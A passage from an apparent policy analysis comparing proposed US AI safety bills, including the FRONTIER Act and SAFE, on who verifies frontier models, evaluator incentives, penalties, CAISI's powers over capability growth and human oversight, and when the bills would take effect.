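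The bills also differ on who should do the testing. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, praised the July FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could improve the tests, or it could reward the verifiers that developers find easiest to satisfy. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on the results, but an evaluator might still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract. SAFE avoids this problem by using government staff, which again raises the question of whether CAISI could hire enough of them.

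SAFE has civil penalties too, and its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It goes furthest in letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit on the leading closed developers would also give open models time to catch up, unless it applied to open-model developers as well.

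None of these texts is close to becoming law. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, though its emergency powers would begin almost at once. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, they will have matched the closed models available at enactment for about a year by the time SAFE's main duties begin.
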